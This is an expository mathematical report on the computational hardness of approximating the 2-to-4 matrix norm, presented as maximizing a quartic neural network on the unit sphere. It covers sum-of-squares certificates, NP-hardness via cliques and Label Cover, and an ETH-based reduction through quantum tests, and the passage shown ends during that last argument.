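# How hard it is to approximate the maximum of a quartic polynomial on the sphere: the 2-to-4 norm problem

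## The problem: the largest output of a quartic network on the sphere

The 2-to-4 norm of a matrix A is the largest 4-norm of Ax over all vectors x of Euclidean length 1, where the 4-norm of a vector is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of its entries. The spectral norm is defined the same way, except that it measures Ax by its Euclidean length instead of its 4-norm. A laptop can compute the spectral norm of a matrix with thousands of rows in seconds. But no known algorithm always approximates the 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The best approximation factor that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee is an open question.

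This number comes up in several fields. In *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications*, Barak, Brandão and colleagues (2014) began the study of how hard it is to approximate, and connected it to quantum entanglement and a conjecture about graphs. In statistics, the rows of A are data points, and the norm gives, up to scaling, the largest fourth moment of the data along any direction. In *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm*, Hopkins and Tiegel (2026) trace several recent algorithms for estimating means and fitting regressions from corrupted data back to bounds on this norm. A small neural network gives the most concrete picture of the norm.

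### From a network to a norm

Take a network with d inputs, collected in a vector x, and n hidden units. Hidden unit i has a weight vector aᵢ, computes the inner product aᵢ·x and raises it to the fourth power. The output adds up the results:

f(x) = (a₁·x)⁴ + (a₂·x)⁴ + … + (aₙ·x)⁴.

Two layers of squaring units can compute the same function. The first layer computes (aᵢ·x)², the second squares each result, and the output is the sum. Either way, f is a homogeneous quartic, a polynomial in which every term has degree four.

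Let A be the n × d matrix whose rows are the weight vectors aᵢ. The entries of Ax are the values aᵢ·x, so f(x) is the fourth power of the 4-norm of Ax, and the largest output over all inputs of length 1 is the fourth power of the 2-to-4 norm of A. The two problems are therefore equivalent. Multiplying x by R multiplies f(x) by R⁴, so the maximum over all inputs of length at most R is R⁴ times the maximum on the unit sphere.

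A network with a single squaring layer computes g(x) = (a₁·x)² + … + (aₙ·x)², and its largest output on the unit sphere is easy to find. If A is the matrix with rows a₁, …, aₙ, then g(x) = xᵀ(AᵀA)x. The d × d matrix AᵀA is symmetric, so it has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. In the coordinates c₁, …, c_d that they define, g is λ₁c₁² + … + λ_dc_d², where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues. On the unit sphere the cⱼ² add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and its maximum is the largest eigenvalue.

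Quartics have no counterpart to this change of coordinates, and the difficulty appears even in two dimensions. With rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), the single squaring layer computes x² + 4y², and an input that starts near (1, 0) and climbs uphill along the circle ends at (0, 1), where the output reaches its maximum of 4. The quartic network with the same rows computes x⁴ + 16y⁴, which has a local maximum of 1 at (1, 0). The same climb now stops there, at a sixteenth of the true maximum. In two dimensions one can still find the true maximum by checking points around the whole circle, but a grid on the sphere in d dimensions needs a number of points exponential in d, so this search quickly becomes infeasible as d grows.

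### Quartics with weights of both signs

Nothing in the network above subtracts. If the output layer may also use negative weights, f(x) = w₁(a₁·x)⁴ + … + wₙ(aₙ·x)⁴, the class of functions grows to include every homogeneous quartic. The polynomial x²y² shows the difference. It cannot be a sum of fourth powers, since it has no x⁴ term, which forces every weight on x to be zero. With negative weights it is easy to write down:

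12x²y² = (x + y)⁴ + (x − y)⁴ − 2x⁴ − 2y⁴.

Two layers of squaring translate to the 2-to-4 norm only if the second layer squares each first-layer unit separately. A second layer that mixes those units before squaring also produces x²y² terms.

The 2-to-4 norm is thus a special case, so an algorithm for all quartics also works for sums of fourth powers. A proof that sums of fourth powers are hard to maximize also applies to general quartics. But a proof that general quartics are hard might depend on negative weights, and then it would not apply to sums of fourth powers.

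Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016) point out in *Weak Decoupling, Polynomial Folds, and Approximate Optimization over the Sphere* that the maximum of an even-degree polynomial on the sphere may be zero or negative, in which case "within a factor of 10" has no sensible meaning. Even when the maximum is positive, a coarse approximation method for general quartics could be turned into a fine one. Suppose that a general quartic f has maximum 4.5, and subtract 4(x₁² + … + x_d²)², which equals 4 everywhere on the sphere. The shifted polynomial has maximum 0.5, so a method guaranteed to come within a factor of 10 of the maximum finds a point where the shifted polynomial is at least 0.05. At that point f is at least 4.05, which is within 10% of its maximum. For general quartics, Bhattiprolu and colleagues therefore approximate the largest absolute value of f. For sums of fourth powers, the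 maximum and the largest absolute value are the same, because the output is never negative. The shifting trick also fails for these sums, because subtracting a constant close to the maximum produces a polynomial that is negative over much of the sphere and so is no longer a sum of fourth powers.

### An example with three hidden units

Let the network have two inputs, x and y, and three hidden units with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its output is

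f(x, y) = x⁴ + y⁴ + (x + y)⁴.

On the unit circle x = cos θ and y = sin θ. Write S for sin 2θ, which equals 2xy and runs between −1 and 1. Since x² + y² = 1, the first two terms add up to 1 − 2x²y² = 1 − S²/2, and the third is (1 + S)² = 1 + 2S + S². Altogether

f = 2 + 2S + S²/2.

This increases with S over the whole range, so the maximum is 4.5, at S = 1, where x = y = 1/√2. The hidden units there are 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, and the third contributes 4 of the 4.5. The smallest output on the circle, at S = −1, is 0.5. The 2-to-4 norm of the matrix is the fourth root of 4.5, about 1.456.

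This example is easier than most. A single squaring layer with the same rows computes the quadratic x² + y² + (x + y)², and expanding both sides shows that f is half the square of this quadratic. The quadratic's largest eigenvalue is 3, so an eigenvalue computation also gives the maximum of f, 3²/2 = 4.5. The identity fails if the third row is changed to (1, 2).

### Averages, and what a spike is

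Adding hidden units makes the sum of fourth powers larger even if the new units are copies of the old ones. To compare networks of different widths, we can average over the units instead of summing. This gives the expectation norm, in which the 4-norm is the fourth root of the mean of the fourth powers. The two conventions differ by a fixed factor of n to the power 1/4. In the example, the mean of the fourth powers is at most 4.5/3 = 1.5, so the norm is about 1.107 instead of 1.456. An approximation factor is the same in both conventions because the change of scale cancels from the ratio.

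With expectation norms, the 4-norm is large relative to the 2-norm when a small fraction of the hidden units carries most of the activity. Suppose that for some input a fraction μ of the units have the same nonzero absolute value and the rest are zero. Scale the input so that the mean of the squares is 1. Each active unit then has a square of 1/μ, so the mean of the fourth powers is μ × (1/μ)² = 1/μ. This is 1 if all units are equally active and a million if only one unit in a million is active. Barak and colleagues call vectors whose 4-norm is large compared with their 2-norm "spiky", with most of their mass on few entries.

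Two matrices show the extremes. Let the first have d rows, the i-th of which reads off input i and multiplies it by √d. Let the second have 2^d rows, one for every way of filling d places with +1 and −1. For both of them every unit input gives hidden values whose squares average exactly 1, so a single squaring layer cannot tell them apart. Feed (1, 0, …, 0) into the first and a single unit responds, with value √d. The mean of the fourth powers is d²/d = d, and the norm is d to the power 1/4, which grows without limit. For the second matrix the cross terms cancel in pairs, and the mean of the fourth powers comes out as

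3(x₁² + … + x_d²)² − 2(x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴),

which is at most 3 on the unit sphere, whatever d is.

Theorists call the second kind of map hypercontractive, meaning that its 2-to-4 norm, in expectation norms, stays below a constant however large the dimension. In network terms, no unit input can concentrate the hidden layer's activity in a tiny fraction of its units. By the Paley-Zygmund inequality, if the squares of the hidden units average 1 and their fourth powers average at most K, then at least a fraction 1/(4K) of the units have a square of at least one half. For the sign matrix, K is 3, so for every unit input at least one hidden unit in twelve has a square that large.

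A matrix can have a small 2-to-4 norm even if, for some direction, its output is nearly zero and comes from a single hidden unit, because that output is too small to affect the norm. Hopkins and Tiegel therefore distinguish two conditions that normalize the hidden values differently. A bounded fourth moment compares the hidden values with the length of the input, while a hypercontractive one compares them with their own mean square. The conditions coincide for matrices like the two above, where the mean square is 1 for every unit input.

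There is one more description of the same maximum. Replace the four copies of x in each fourth power by four separate unit vectors and consider

T(u, v, w, z) = Σᵢ (aᵢ·u)(aᵢ·v)(aᵢ·w)(aᵢ·z).

The largest value of such a multilinear form over unit vectors is its injective tensor norm. Allowing four different arguments instead of one repeated argument does not increase the maximum here, because Hölder's inequality bounds T by the product of the 4-norms of Au, Av, Aw and Az, and none of those exceeds the 2-to-4 norm of A. So the injective norm of T equals the maximum of f. Barak and colleagues use this equality to transfer hardness results from tensors, although not every four-argument form arises from a matrix in this way.

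### What counts as an approximation

An algorithm approximates the norm within a factor γ if it can tell whether a matrix has norm at most 1 ("small") or at least γ ("large"). If the norm is in between, it may give either answer. This gap problem is only slightly easier than estimating the norm. To get an estimate, we can divide the matrix by 1, 1.01, 1.01² and so on, and run the algorithm each time. The scale at which the answer changes from "large" to "small" gives the norm within a factor of about 1.01γ.

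An approximation factor of 2 for the norm is a factor of 2⁴ = 16 for the output. If an algorithm approximates the 2-to-4 norm within a factor of 2 and gives an upper bound of 10,000 on the network's output, the true maximum could be as low as 625. Hopkins and Tiegel state their guarantees for the norm, while Bhattiprolu and colleagues state theirs for the polynomial. This report uses "norm factor" and "output factor" to distinguish the two.

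Deciding the gap problem is one of three related tasks. The second is to find a unit vector x for which f(x) is within the promised factor of the maximum. An engineer who runs gradient ascent from many starting points is attempting this, and the largest value found is a lower bound on the maximum. The third is to certify an upper bound. Hopkins and Tiegel require the number the algorithm returns to be at least the norm for every matrix (soundness) and at most γ whenever the norm is at most 1 (completeness). Comparing that number with γ then decides the gap problem.

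A search algorithm whose guarantee holds for every matrix also gives an upper bound. If it provably comes within a factor γ of the maximum, multiplying the value it finds by γ gives a sound bound. Gradient ascent has no such guarantee, as the example x⁴ + 16y⁴ shows, so its failure to find a bad input does not prove that none exists. When an algorithm works on most matrices of some random kind but not all, the search may almost always succeed even though nobody can show that a given matrix is one of the good ones. Some uses also need a certificate of a particular algebraic form. For example, the statistical applications that Hopkins and Tiegel treat require sum-of-squares proofs.

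### Proofs by sums of squares

For the three-unit network the claim that the output never exceeds 4.5 has a short proof that makes no mention of angles:

4.5(x² + y²)² − f(x, y) = ½(x² − y²)² + 2(x − y)²(x² + y²).

Multiplying out confirms the identity, since both sides equal 2.5x⁴ − 4x³y + 3x²y² − 4xy³ + 2.5y⁴. The last term on the right equals 2(x² − xy)² + 2(xy − y²)², so the right-hand side is a sum of three squares of quadratic polynomials and cannot be negative. On the unit circle, x² + y² = 1, so the identity gives f ≤ 4.5. Both terms on the right are zero at x = y, where f reaches its maximum, as they must be if the bound is tight.

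This is a sum-of-squares certificate, or SoS certificate. In the general form that Barak and colleagues give, a proof that f is at most c on the unit sphere is an identity

c − f(x) = R₁(x)² + … + R_k(x)² + (x₁² + … + x_d² − 1)·Q(x),

in which the R's and Q are polynomials. The last term disappears on the sphere, and the rest is at least zero. The example fits this pattern with Q = −4.5(x² + y² + 1). The degree of the certificate is the largest degree that the squares and the last product may reach, so the one above has degree 4, the lowest that makes sense for a quartic. Some authors count the same limit in "rounds". A higher degree admits more polynomials into the identity and can only bring the provable bound down.

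How would one find such an identity without guessing? Write the quartic as a matrix acting on products of inputs. For two inputs the products are x², xy, yx and y², and a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix M represents f if multiplying it from both sides by this list gives f. Many matrices do, because several entries feed the same term of the polynomial. For the example the following matrix works whenever 2t + 4u = 6, the coefficient of x²y² in f:

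| | x² | xy | yx | y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 1 | 1 | t |
| xy | 1 | u | u | 1 |
| yx | 1 | u | u | 1 |
| y² | t | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On the unit circle the list of products has length 1, so the largest eigenvalue of any such M bounds f from above. Setting t = u = 1, which flattens the network's coefficients into a matrix, gives a bound of (5 + √17)/2, or about 4.56, which is slightly too high. Its eigenvector has an xy entry about 0.78 times its x² entry, and no input with x² = y² produces that ratio. Setting t = ½ and u = 5/4 lowers the largest eigenvalue to exactly 4.5. The eigenvector is then (½, ½, ½, ½), which is the list of products for x = y = 1/√2, so f equals 4.5 at that input.

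Bhattiprolu and colleagues define the degree-4 SoS bound this way, as the smallest top eigenvalue among the matrices that represent the quartic. Finding it is a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, which computers can solve in polynomial time. That time can still be long. With d inputs, the matrix has d² rows at degree 4 and d³ at degree 6, and in general the running time grows like d raised to a constant multiple of the degree. For a thousand inputs, the degree-4 matrix already has a trillion entries.

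A certificate for the sign matrix of the previous pages follows directly from its formula. The difference between 3(x₁² + … + x_d²)² and the mean of the fourth powers is 2(x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴), which is a sum of d squares because each x⁴ is the square of x². So d squares are enough to bound the average over 2^d hidden units. Barak and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the inputs are the coefficients of a polynomial of degree k in several ±1 variables and the hidden units are its values at all the sign patterns. In this setting too, the standard bound, 9^k on the mean fourth power for inputs of length 1, has a degree-4 SoS proof. They found this "somewhat surprising", since earlier work had used the same inequality to build examples that were supposed to be hard to certify.

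David Hilbert proved in 1888 that every nonnegative quartic form in at most three variables is a sum of squares, so the best degree-4 SoS bound equals the true maximum for networks with up to three inputs. He also proved that with four or more variables, some nonnegative quartics are not sums of squares. For networks with four or more inputs, the best SoS bound of a given degree may therefore exceed the maximum, and nothing so far limits by how much.

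### The vocabulary of hardness

Claims that no fast algorithm exists use a few notions from complexity theory. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A reduction is a fast translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answer, so a fast algorithm for the second problem gives one for the first. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true-or-false values for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "a or b or c" and each of a, b and c is a variable or its negation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) calls 3-SAT the prototypical problem from which all the other hardest problems in NP derive.

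The gap problem for the 2-to-4 norm fits this scheme only when the norm is large. In that case, a unit vector with a large output, written to enough decimal places, is a short proof that can be checked by multiplying the vector by A and computing the output. If the norm is small, no comparable proof is known for every matrix, and SoS certificates are the most systematic attempt to supply one. If P equaled NP, this asymmetry would disappear, and both answers would be easy to reach. Whether P equals NP was still open as of December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

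To show that the norm is hard to approximate within a factor γ, one therefore looks for a reduction that turns a satisfiable 3-SAT formula into a matrix of large norm and an unsatisfiable one into a matrix whose norm is smaller by the factor γ. The strength of the result depends on the size of this gap and on how much larger the matrix is than the formula. If the matrix's size is polynomial in the formula's size, assuming P ≠ NP is enough. If it grows faster, the argument needs a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, such as the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in October 2026 to have refuted.

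## What follows from P ≠ NP alone

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would prove P = NP. A short argument about graphs shows that maximizing a quartic on the sphere exactly is NP-hard. It also shows how quickly the hardness disappears once approximate answers are allowed.

### Cliques as maxima of quartics

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph of which every two are joined by an edge. Finding ω, the size of the largest clique, is NP-hard. Take a graph with d vertices, assign an input yᵢ to each vertex, and let

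f(y) = the sum of yᵢ²yⱼ² over all ordered pairs (i, j) of adjacent vertices,

so that each edge counts twice. The maximum of f on the unit sphere is exactly 1 − 1/ω.

To see this, set xᵢ = yᵢ². The sphere becomes the simplex, the set of nonnegative weights x₁, …, x_d that add up to 1, and f becomes the quadratic that sums xᵢxⱼ over the same pairs. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus found the maximum of this quadratic in 1965. Rota Bulò and Pelillo recount that Motzkin and Straus wanted a new proof of Turán's theorem, which limits the number of edges in a graph without large cliques.

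Give each vertex of a largest clique the weight 1/ω. The clique has ω(ω − 1) ordered pairs, and each contributes 1/ω², so f equals 1 − 1/ω. To show that f cannot be larger, the course notes *Lecture 4* (2016) shift weight between vertices. Suppose two vertices with positive weight are not adjacent. No term of f contains both weights, so moving weight from one to the other changes f linearly. Moving all of it to the vertex whose neighbours carry more weight therefore cannot lower f. Repeating this step leaves positive weight only on a clique of some size k. There, f equals (x₁ + … + x_k)² − (x₁² + … + x_k²), which is 1 minus the sum of the squares. The squares of k weights that add up to 1 add up to at least 1/k, so f is at most 1 − 1/k. This is at most 1 − 1/ω because k is at most ω.

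An algorithm that maximizes quartics exactly would therefore find ω. But it would need great precision, because the maximum is 0.99 for ω = 100 and 0.9901 for ω = 101, a difference of about 0.0001. An algorithm with an error of 1% could not distinguish a largest clique of 100 vertices from one of 1,000. Approximating the maximum within a factor of 2 is trivial for these quartics, because it lies between ½ and 1 for every graph with at least one edge.

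Starting from a stronger hardness result for cliques does not help much. Ghosh (2025), in *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies*, cites Johan Håstad's result that the largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them, is hard to approximate within a factor of d to the power 1 − ε for any ε > 0. An independent set becomes a clique if we swap edges and non-edges, so the largest clique is just as hard to approximate. But the maximum is given by 1 − 1/ω, so a large gap between clique sizes becomes a small gap between maxima. For example, cliques of 1,000 and 100,000 vertices give maxima of 0.999 and 0.99999, which are less than 0.1% apart.

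For these quartics, a coarse approximation can be computed in polynomial time. An algorithm can get within 1% by first checking whether the graph has a clique of 100 vertices. If it does, the maximum is between 0.99 and 1. If it does not, trying all smaller sets finds ω and hence the exact maximum. There are fewer than d¹⁰⁰ sets of 100 vertices, so the time is polynomial in d, although no computer could carry out the search for a large graph. This is a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS), which means that there is a polynomial-time algorithm for every fixed error ε, but the power of d may grow as ε shrinks. The clique reduction rules out only a fully polynomial scheme (FPTAS), whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. An FPTAS could reach an error below 1/d² in polynomial time and so determine ω.

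Choosing a different graph does not remove this limitation. Bhattiprolu and colleagues noted in 2016 that polynomials of any fixed degree have a PTAS on the simplex. A quartic in which every input appears only as a square becomes a quadratic on the simplex, so it cannot be hard to approximate within a constant factor. A reduction that proves constant-factor hardness must therefore use quartics in which the signs of the inputs matter.

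The shifting trick from the previous section does not help either. Subtracting 0.99(y₁² + … + y_d²)² from f lowers the signed maximum to 0 for ω = 100 and to about 0.0001 for ω = 101. But the largest absolute value is 0.99 in both cases, because f is zero when only one input is nonzero, so the shifted polynomial is −0.99 there.

### Cubics and other balls

Nesterov (2003), in *Random walk in a simplex and quadratic optimization over convex polytopes*, proved that maximizing a cubic or quartic form over the Euclidean ball is NP-hard. His cubic is built from a graph, with a variable xᵢ for each vertex and a variable zᵢⱼ for each pair of non-adjacent vertices, and is the sum of the products xᵢxⱼzᵢⱼ. For a given x and a given length of z, the best z is proportional to the list of products xᵢxⱼ. The cubic then equals the length of z times the square root of the sum of xᵢ²xⱼ² over non-adjacent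 pairs, and that sum is half the clique quartic of the complement graph. With the best split of the total length between x and z, the maximum is a constant times √(1 − 1/α), where α is the size of the graph's largest independent set. The square root roughly halves the small relative gap, so this reduction also excludes only an FPTAS.

Hou and So (2017), in *Hardness and Approximation Results for L_p-Ball Constrained Homogeneous Polynomial Optimization Problems*, extended the hardness result for exact maximization to every degree from 3 upwards and to every L_p ball with p from 2 to infinity. The L_p ball contains the vectors whose p-norm is at most 1, so p = 2 gives the Euclidean ball and p = ∞ gives a cube. They begin with multilinear forms, which take several vectors as inputs. For p above 2 they start from a matrix norm already known to be NP-hard, and for p = 2 from a known result about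 forms with three inputs. To raise the degree, they multiply the form by extra scalar inputs between −1 and 1. The best choice for each scalar is 1 or −1, so the maximum does not change. Finally, they combine all the inputs into one long vector to obtain an ordinary homogeneous polynomial. The proof gives no approximation factor.

### The result for the 2-to-4 norm

Like x²y² in the previous section, the clique quartic and the polynomial that Hou and So obtain in degree four have no yᵢ⁴ terms, so they are not sums of fourth powers. For the clique quartic, adding a constant repairs this. Let D be the largest number of neighbours that any vertex has, and consider

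g(y) = f(y) + (D/2)(y₁² + … + y_d²)².

On the unit sphere the maximum of g is D/2 + 1 − 1/ω. For a graph with two vertices and one edge, D = 1 and ω = 2, and multiplying out shows that

g = ¼(y₁ + y₂)⁴ + ¼(y₁ − y₂)⁴,

whose maximum on the circle is 1, as the formula predicts.

Two identities from the previous section give the general case. In the first, 12yᵢ²yⱼ² equals the sum of two fourth powers minus 2(yᵢ⁴ + yⱼ⁴). Summing over all edges shows that f equals a sum of fourth powers minus at most (D/3)yᵢ⁴ for each vertex. The second, the formula for the sign matrix, can be rearranged to show that (y₁² + … + y_d²)² equals one third of the mean of (±y₁ ± … ± y_d)⁴ over all sign patterns, plus two thirds of the sum of the yᵢ⁴. Adding D/2 times this square to f therefore adds (D/3)yᵢ⁴ for each vertex, which is enough to cancel the negative terms.

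Using all 2^d sign patterns would make the matrix exponentially large. But each term in the expansion of a fourth power involves at most four signs, so the signs only need to be independent in any four positions. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses a construction by Alon, Babai and Itai that achieves this with about d² patterns. The matrix therefore has polynomial size, and computing the 2-to-4 norm exactly is NP-hard.

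But adding the constant shrinks the relative gap further. For a graph with 1,000 vertices in which some vertex is joined to all the others, the largest outputs for ω = 100 and ω = 101 are both about 500.49 and differ by roughly two parts in ten million. The norms are the fourth roots of these outputs, so their relative difference is about a quarter of that.

Barak and colleagues proved the first hardness result for this norm by a different route, reducing from 3-SAT through quantum entanglement. Before this, no hardness was known for any p-to-q norm with p below q, even for exact computation. For a formula with s variables and a number of clauses proportional to s, their reduction produces a matrix of size polynomial in s. The norms in the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases differ by a factor of at least 1 + 1/(s·polylog s), where polylog s is a fixed power of log s. The 2-to-4 norm is therefore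 NP-hard to approximate within a factor of 1 + 1/poly. Bhattiprolu and colleagues restated the theorem in 2018 with a much larger gap, 1/n to a power that tends to zero, but the proof by Barak and colleagues does not give that gap.

For s = 1,000, the guaranteed gap in the norm is no more than about 0.1%, and it shrinks as the formula grows. Taking tensor powers of the matrix would amplify the gap, but reaching a factor of 2 takes on the order of s copies, which makes the matrix exponentially large.

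### The same network on a different ball

The 3-to-4 norm of A uses the same network, with its sum of fourth powers, but a different set of allowed inputs. The inputs must satisfy |x₁|³ + … + |x_d|³ ≤ 1, rather than having squares that add up to at most 1, and the norm is the fourth root of the largest output. In general, the p-to-q norm of A is the largest q-norm of Ax over vectors x with p-norm 1. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the 3-to-4 norm within any constant factor.

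This is a special case of what Bhattiprolu and colleagues proved in 2018. If 2 < p ≤ q < ∞, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the p-to-q norm within any constant factor unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. If q is an even integer, their reduction needs no randomness and P ≠ NP is enough. For n × n matrices, they also rule out factors of 2 to the power (log n)^(1−ε), which is nearly a fixed power of n, for every ε > 0. This result needs the stronger assumption that randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2 raised to a fixed power of log n. Transposing the matrix turns a norm with both indices above 2 into one with both below 2, so the same results hold for 1 < p ≤ q < 2, with a corresponding change to the even-integer condition. The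 case p ≤ 2 ≤ q, which includes the 2-to-4 norm, remains open.

The proof first shows that the 2-to-r norm is hard to approximate for r below 2. It starts from Label Cover, in which each vertex of a graph gets one of R labels and each edge sets a condition on the labels at its ends. It is NP-hard to tell whether some labelling satisfies every edge or no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of them. The reduction gives each vertex a block of 2^R coordinates, one for every pattern of R signs. Label 5, for example, corresponds to the block whose entry for each pattern is the fifth sign. The matrix A keeps only the linear part of each block, a weighted sum of the R signs, and projects the weights onto those consistent with the edge conditions. If a labelling satisfies every edge, the corresponding vector x has entries ±1 and Ax = x.

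When norms are defined by averaging over coordinates, this vector has r-norm 1. If a block's weights are spread over many labels, its entries look like draws from a normal distribution. If the squares of these entries average 1, their r-norm is close to γᵣ, the r-norm of a standard normal variable. This value is below 1 for r below 2, and is about 0.80 for r = 1. Under this normalization, a block with a noticeably higher r-norm must have a few large weights, which identify candidate labels.

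A vector could still avoid the edge conditions by placing all its weight on a few vertices. If it uses only a fraction μ of them and the overall mean square is still 1, the mean r-th power of the block lengths is μ to the power 1 − r/2. For μ = 1/100, this is 0.1 when r = 1 and 100 when r = 4, compared with 1 for a vector spread evenly over the vertices. The 4-norm is therefore larger for a vector that is zero on 99% of the vertices, even though such a vector carries no useful information about a labelling of the whole graph. Bhattiprolu and colleagues use r < 2 at this point, when they apply Jensen's inequality. They consider forcing the weight to spread by adding more edge conditions, but this seems to need far denser Label Cover instances than those for which hardness is known.

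The rest of the proof converts this result into one for p-to-q norms. Transposing the matrix gives hardness for the p-to-2 norm, where p = r/(r − 1) is greater than 2. Multiplying A by a suitable tall matrix B then replaces the 2-norm of the output with a q-norm. For q = 4, B can be the reduced sign matrix. The mean fourth power of its output is at most 3 for every unit vector, and it is 3 − 2/d for a unit vector whose d entries all have the same absolute value, as in the satisfiable case. This gives a gap of nearly 1/γᵣ for the p-to-4 norm, and tensor powers increase the gap to any constant.

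The gap is about 1.15 for p = 4, 1.11 for p = 3, 1.02 for p = 2.1 and 1.002 for p = 2.01. At p = 2, r is also 2 and γᵣ is 1, so there is no gap to amplify. The intermediate problem is then to compute the 2-to-2 norm, or spectral norm, which is easy.

Choosing p slightly above 2 and treating the p-norm as a 2-norm also fails. For p = 2 + δ with small δ, the two norms of a vector with d entries can differ by a factor of about d^(δ/4), which is at least 1 + (δ/4) ln d. The gap is only about 1 + 0.18δ, so for d ≥ 3 the possible error from replacing p by 2 is larger than the gap. Taking tensor powers doesn't help, because it raises both the error and the gap to the same power.

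Bhattiprolu and colleagues take their result as some evidence that the case with 2 between p and q "may be qualitatively different". No later work appears to have closed the gap. In an August 2025 thesis, Ghosh still claimed NP-hardness of approximation for p < q only when 2 lies outside the range from p to q. In May 2026, Hopkins and Tiegel still gave 1 + 1/poly as the factor within which approximating the 2-to-4 norm is known to be NP-hard, and called the understanding of its complexity "very limited". P ≠ NP is not known to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates this norm within a factor of 1.01, or even a PTAS.

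## A reduction from 3-SAT that rules out coarse approximation

If the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the 2-to-4 norm within any constant factor. ETH, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, is the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on s variables in time 2^o(s), where o(s) is any function that grows more slowly than s. It is stronger than P ≠ NP. Trying every assignment takes about 2^s steps. ETH allows an algorithm that takes 1.3^s steps, but not one that takes 2^√s or 2^(s/log s).

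Barak and colleagues prove the strongest known hardness result for this norm. If ETH holds, then for any positive ε and δ with 2ε + δ < 1, no algorithm running in time exp((log N)^(1+δ)) approximates the 2-to-4 norm of every N × N matrix within a factor of exp((log N)^ε). As N grows, this factor eventually exceeds any constant and this running time eventually exceeds any polynomial, so a polynomial-time constant-factor approximation would contradict ETH.

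The proof turns a formula into a matrix in six steps. Most of the steps come from quantum information theory, but the argument needs no physics because its quantum objects are just unit vectors and matrices.

### A formula in which many clauses fail

An unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses may have an assignment that satisfies all but one of them, and checking a few random clauses would almost never find the violated one. The first step therefore uses the PCP theorem to translate the formula into a new one, which is satisfiable if the original is. If the original is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the new clauses.

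*The Power of Unentanglement* (Aaronson, Beigi and colleagues, 2008) uses a version by Irit Dinur that enlarges a formula with s variables only by a factor of polylog s. Two more translations follow. The first makes every variable occur in exactly 29 clauses. The second produces clauses with four literals (variables or their negations), each satisfied if exactly two of the four are true. Both translations enlarge the formula by a constant factor, so if the original number of clauses is proportional to s, the final formula has t = s · polylog s variables.

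The near-linear size is essential because the rest of the reduction produces a matrix whose size is exponential in roughly √t. If the translation squared the size of the formula, √t would be s, and a fast algorithm for the norm would give no improvement over trying all assignments.

### Truth values as signs

The second step encodes an assignment to the t variables as a unit vector with one coordinate per variable, +1/√t if the variable is false and −1/√t if it is true. A quantum state of q qubits is a unit vector with 2^q coordinates, so this vector is a state of log₂ t qubits, and 20 qubits are enough for a million variables. The truth values are in the signs of the coordinates, and any proof of constant-factor hardness has to use these signs.

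A measurement chooses one of several mutually perpendicular directions at random, each with a probability equal to the squared inner product of that direction with the vector. Aaronson and colleagues use measurements to check clauses. They divide the clauses into a constant number of blocks so that no two clauses in a block share a variable, pick a block at random, and measure which clause of the block the vector falls into. This leaves the four coordinates of one random clause, rescaled to length 1. (If the outcome lies outside all the clauses of the block, the test accepts.)

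After a sign flip for each negated variable, a satisfied clause has two plus signs and two minus signs, so its vector is perpendicular to (½, ½, ½, ½). A second measurement rejects if the outcome is that direction. The probability of this is the square of the sum of the signs, divided by 16, which is 0 for a satisfied clause, ¼ if three signs agree and 1 if all four do. A satisfying assignment always passes, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, every sign vector fails with at least a constant probability.

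If the inputs were restricted to sign vectors, a vector with only t coordinates would be enough for the reduction. But the test's acceptance probability is a quadratic form, and its maximum over all unit vectors is an eigenvalue, which is easy to compute. A vector that is not a sign vector can concentrate its weight on a few variables whose clauses can be satisfied on their own. The Label Cover reduction in the previous section also had to prevent this. Aaronson and colleagues prevent it by using extra copies of the vector.

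### Why about √s copies are enough

The test takes K copies of the vector and pairs up the t coordinates at random. It then measures every copy in the directions (eᵢ + eⱼ)/√2 and (eᵢ − eⱼ)/√2 for each pair (i, j), where eᵢ is the unit vector along coordinate i. If the vector is a sign vector, all copies that land on the same pair give the same direction, which is the sum if the two signs agree and the difference if they do not. The test rejects if two copies land on the same pair but give different directions.

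For entries of sizes a and b, two copies that land on the pair disagree with probability

(a² − b²)² / (2(a² + b²)²).

This is 0 if a = b, 0.18 if one entry is twice the other, and ½ if one entry is zero. Aaronson and colleagues prove that if a vector is far from every sign vector, then with probability at least 1/3 it has many pairs on which copies are likely to disagree.

The number of copies follows from the birthday paradox. A group of 23 people has an even chance of a shared birthday because 23 people form 253 pairs. A million variables give 500,000 pairs of coordinates, and about 830 copies have an even chance that two of them land on the same pair. An uneven distribution only makes such collisions more likely. The 830 copies take up about 16,600 qubits, compared with a million bits for the assignment. In general, K is proportional to √t.

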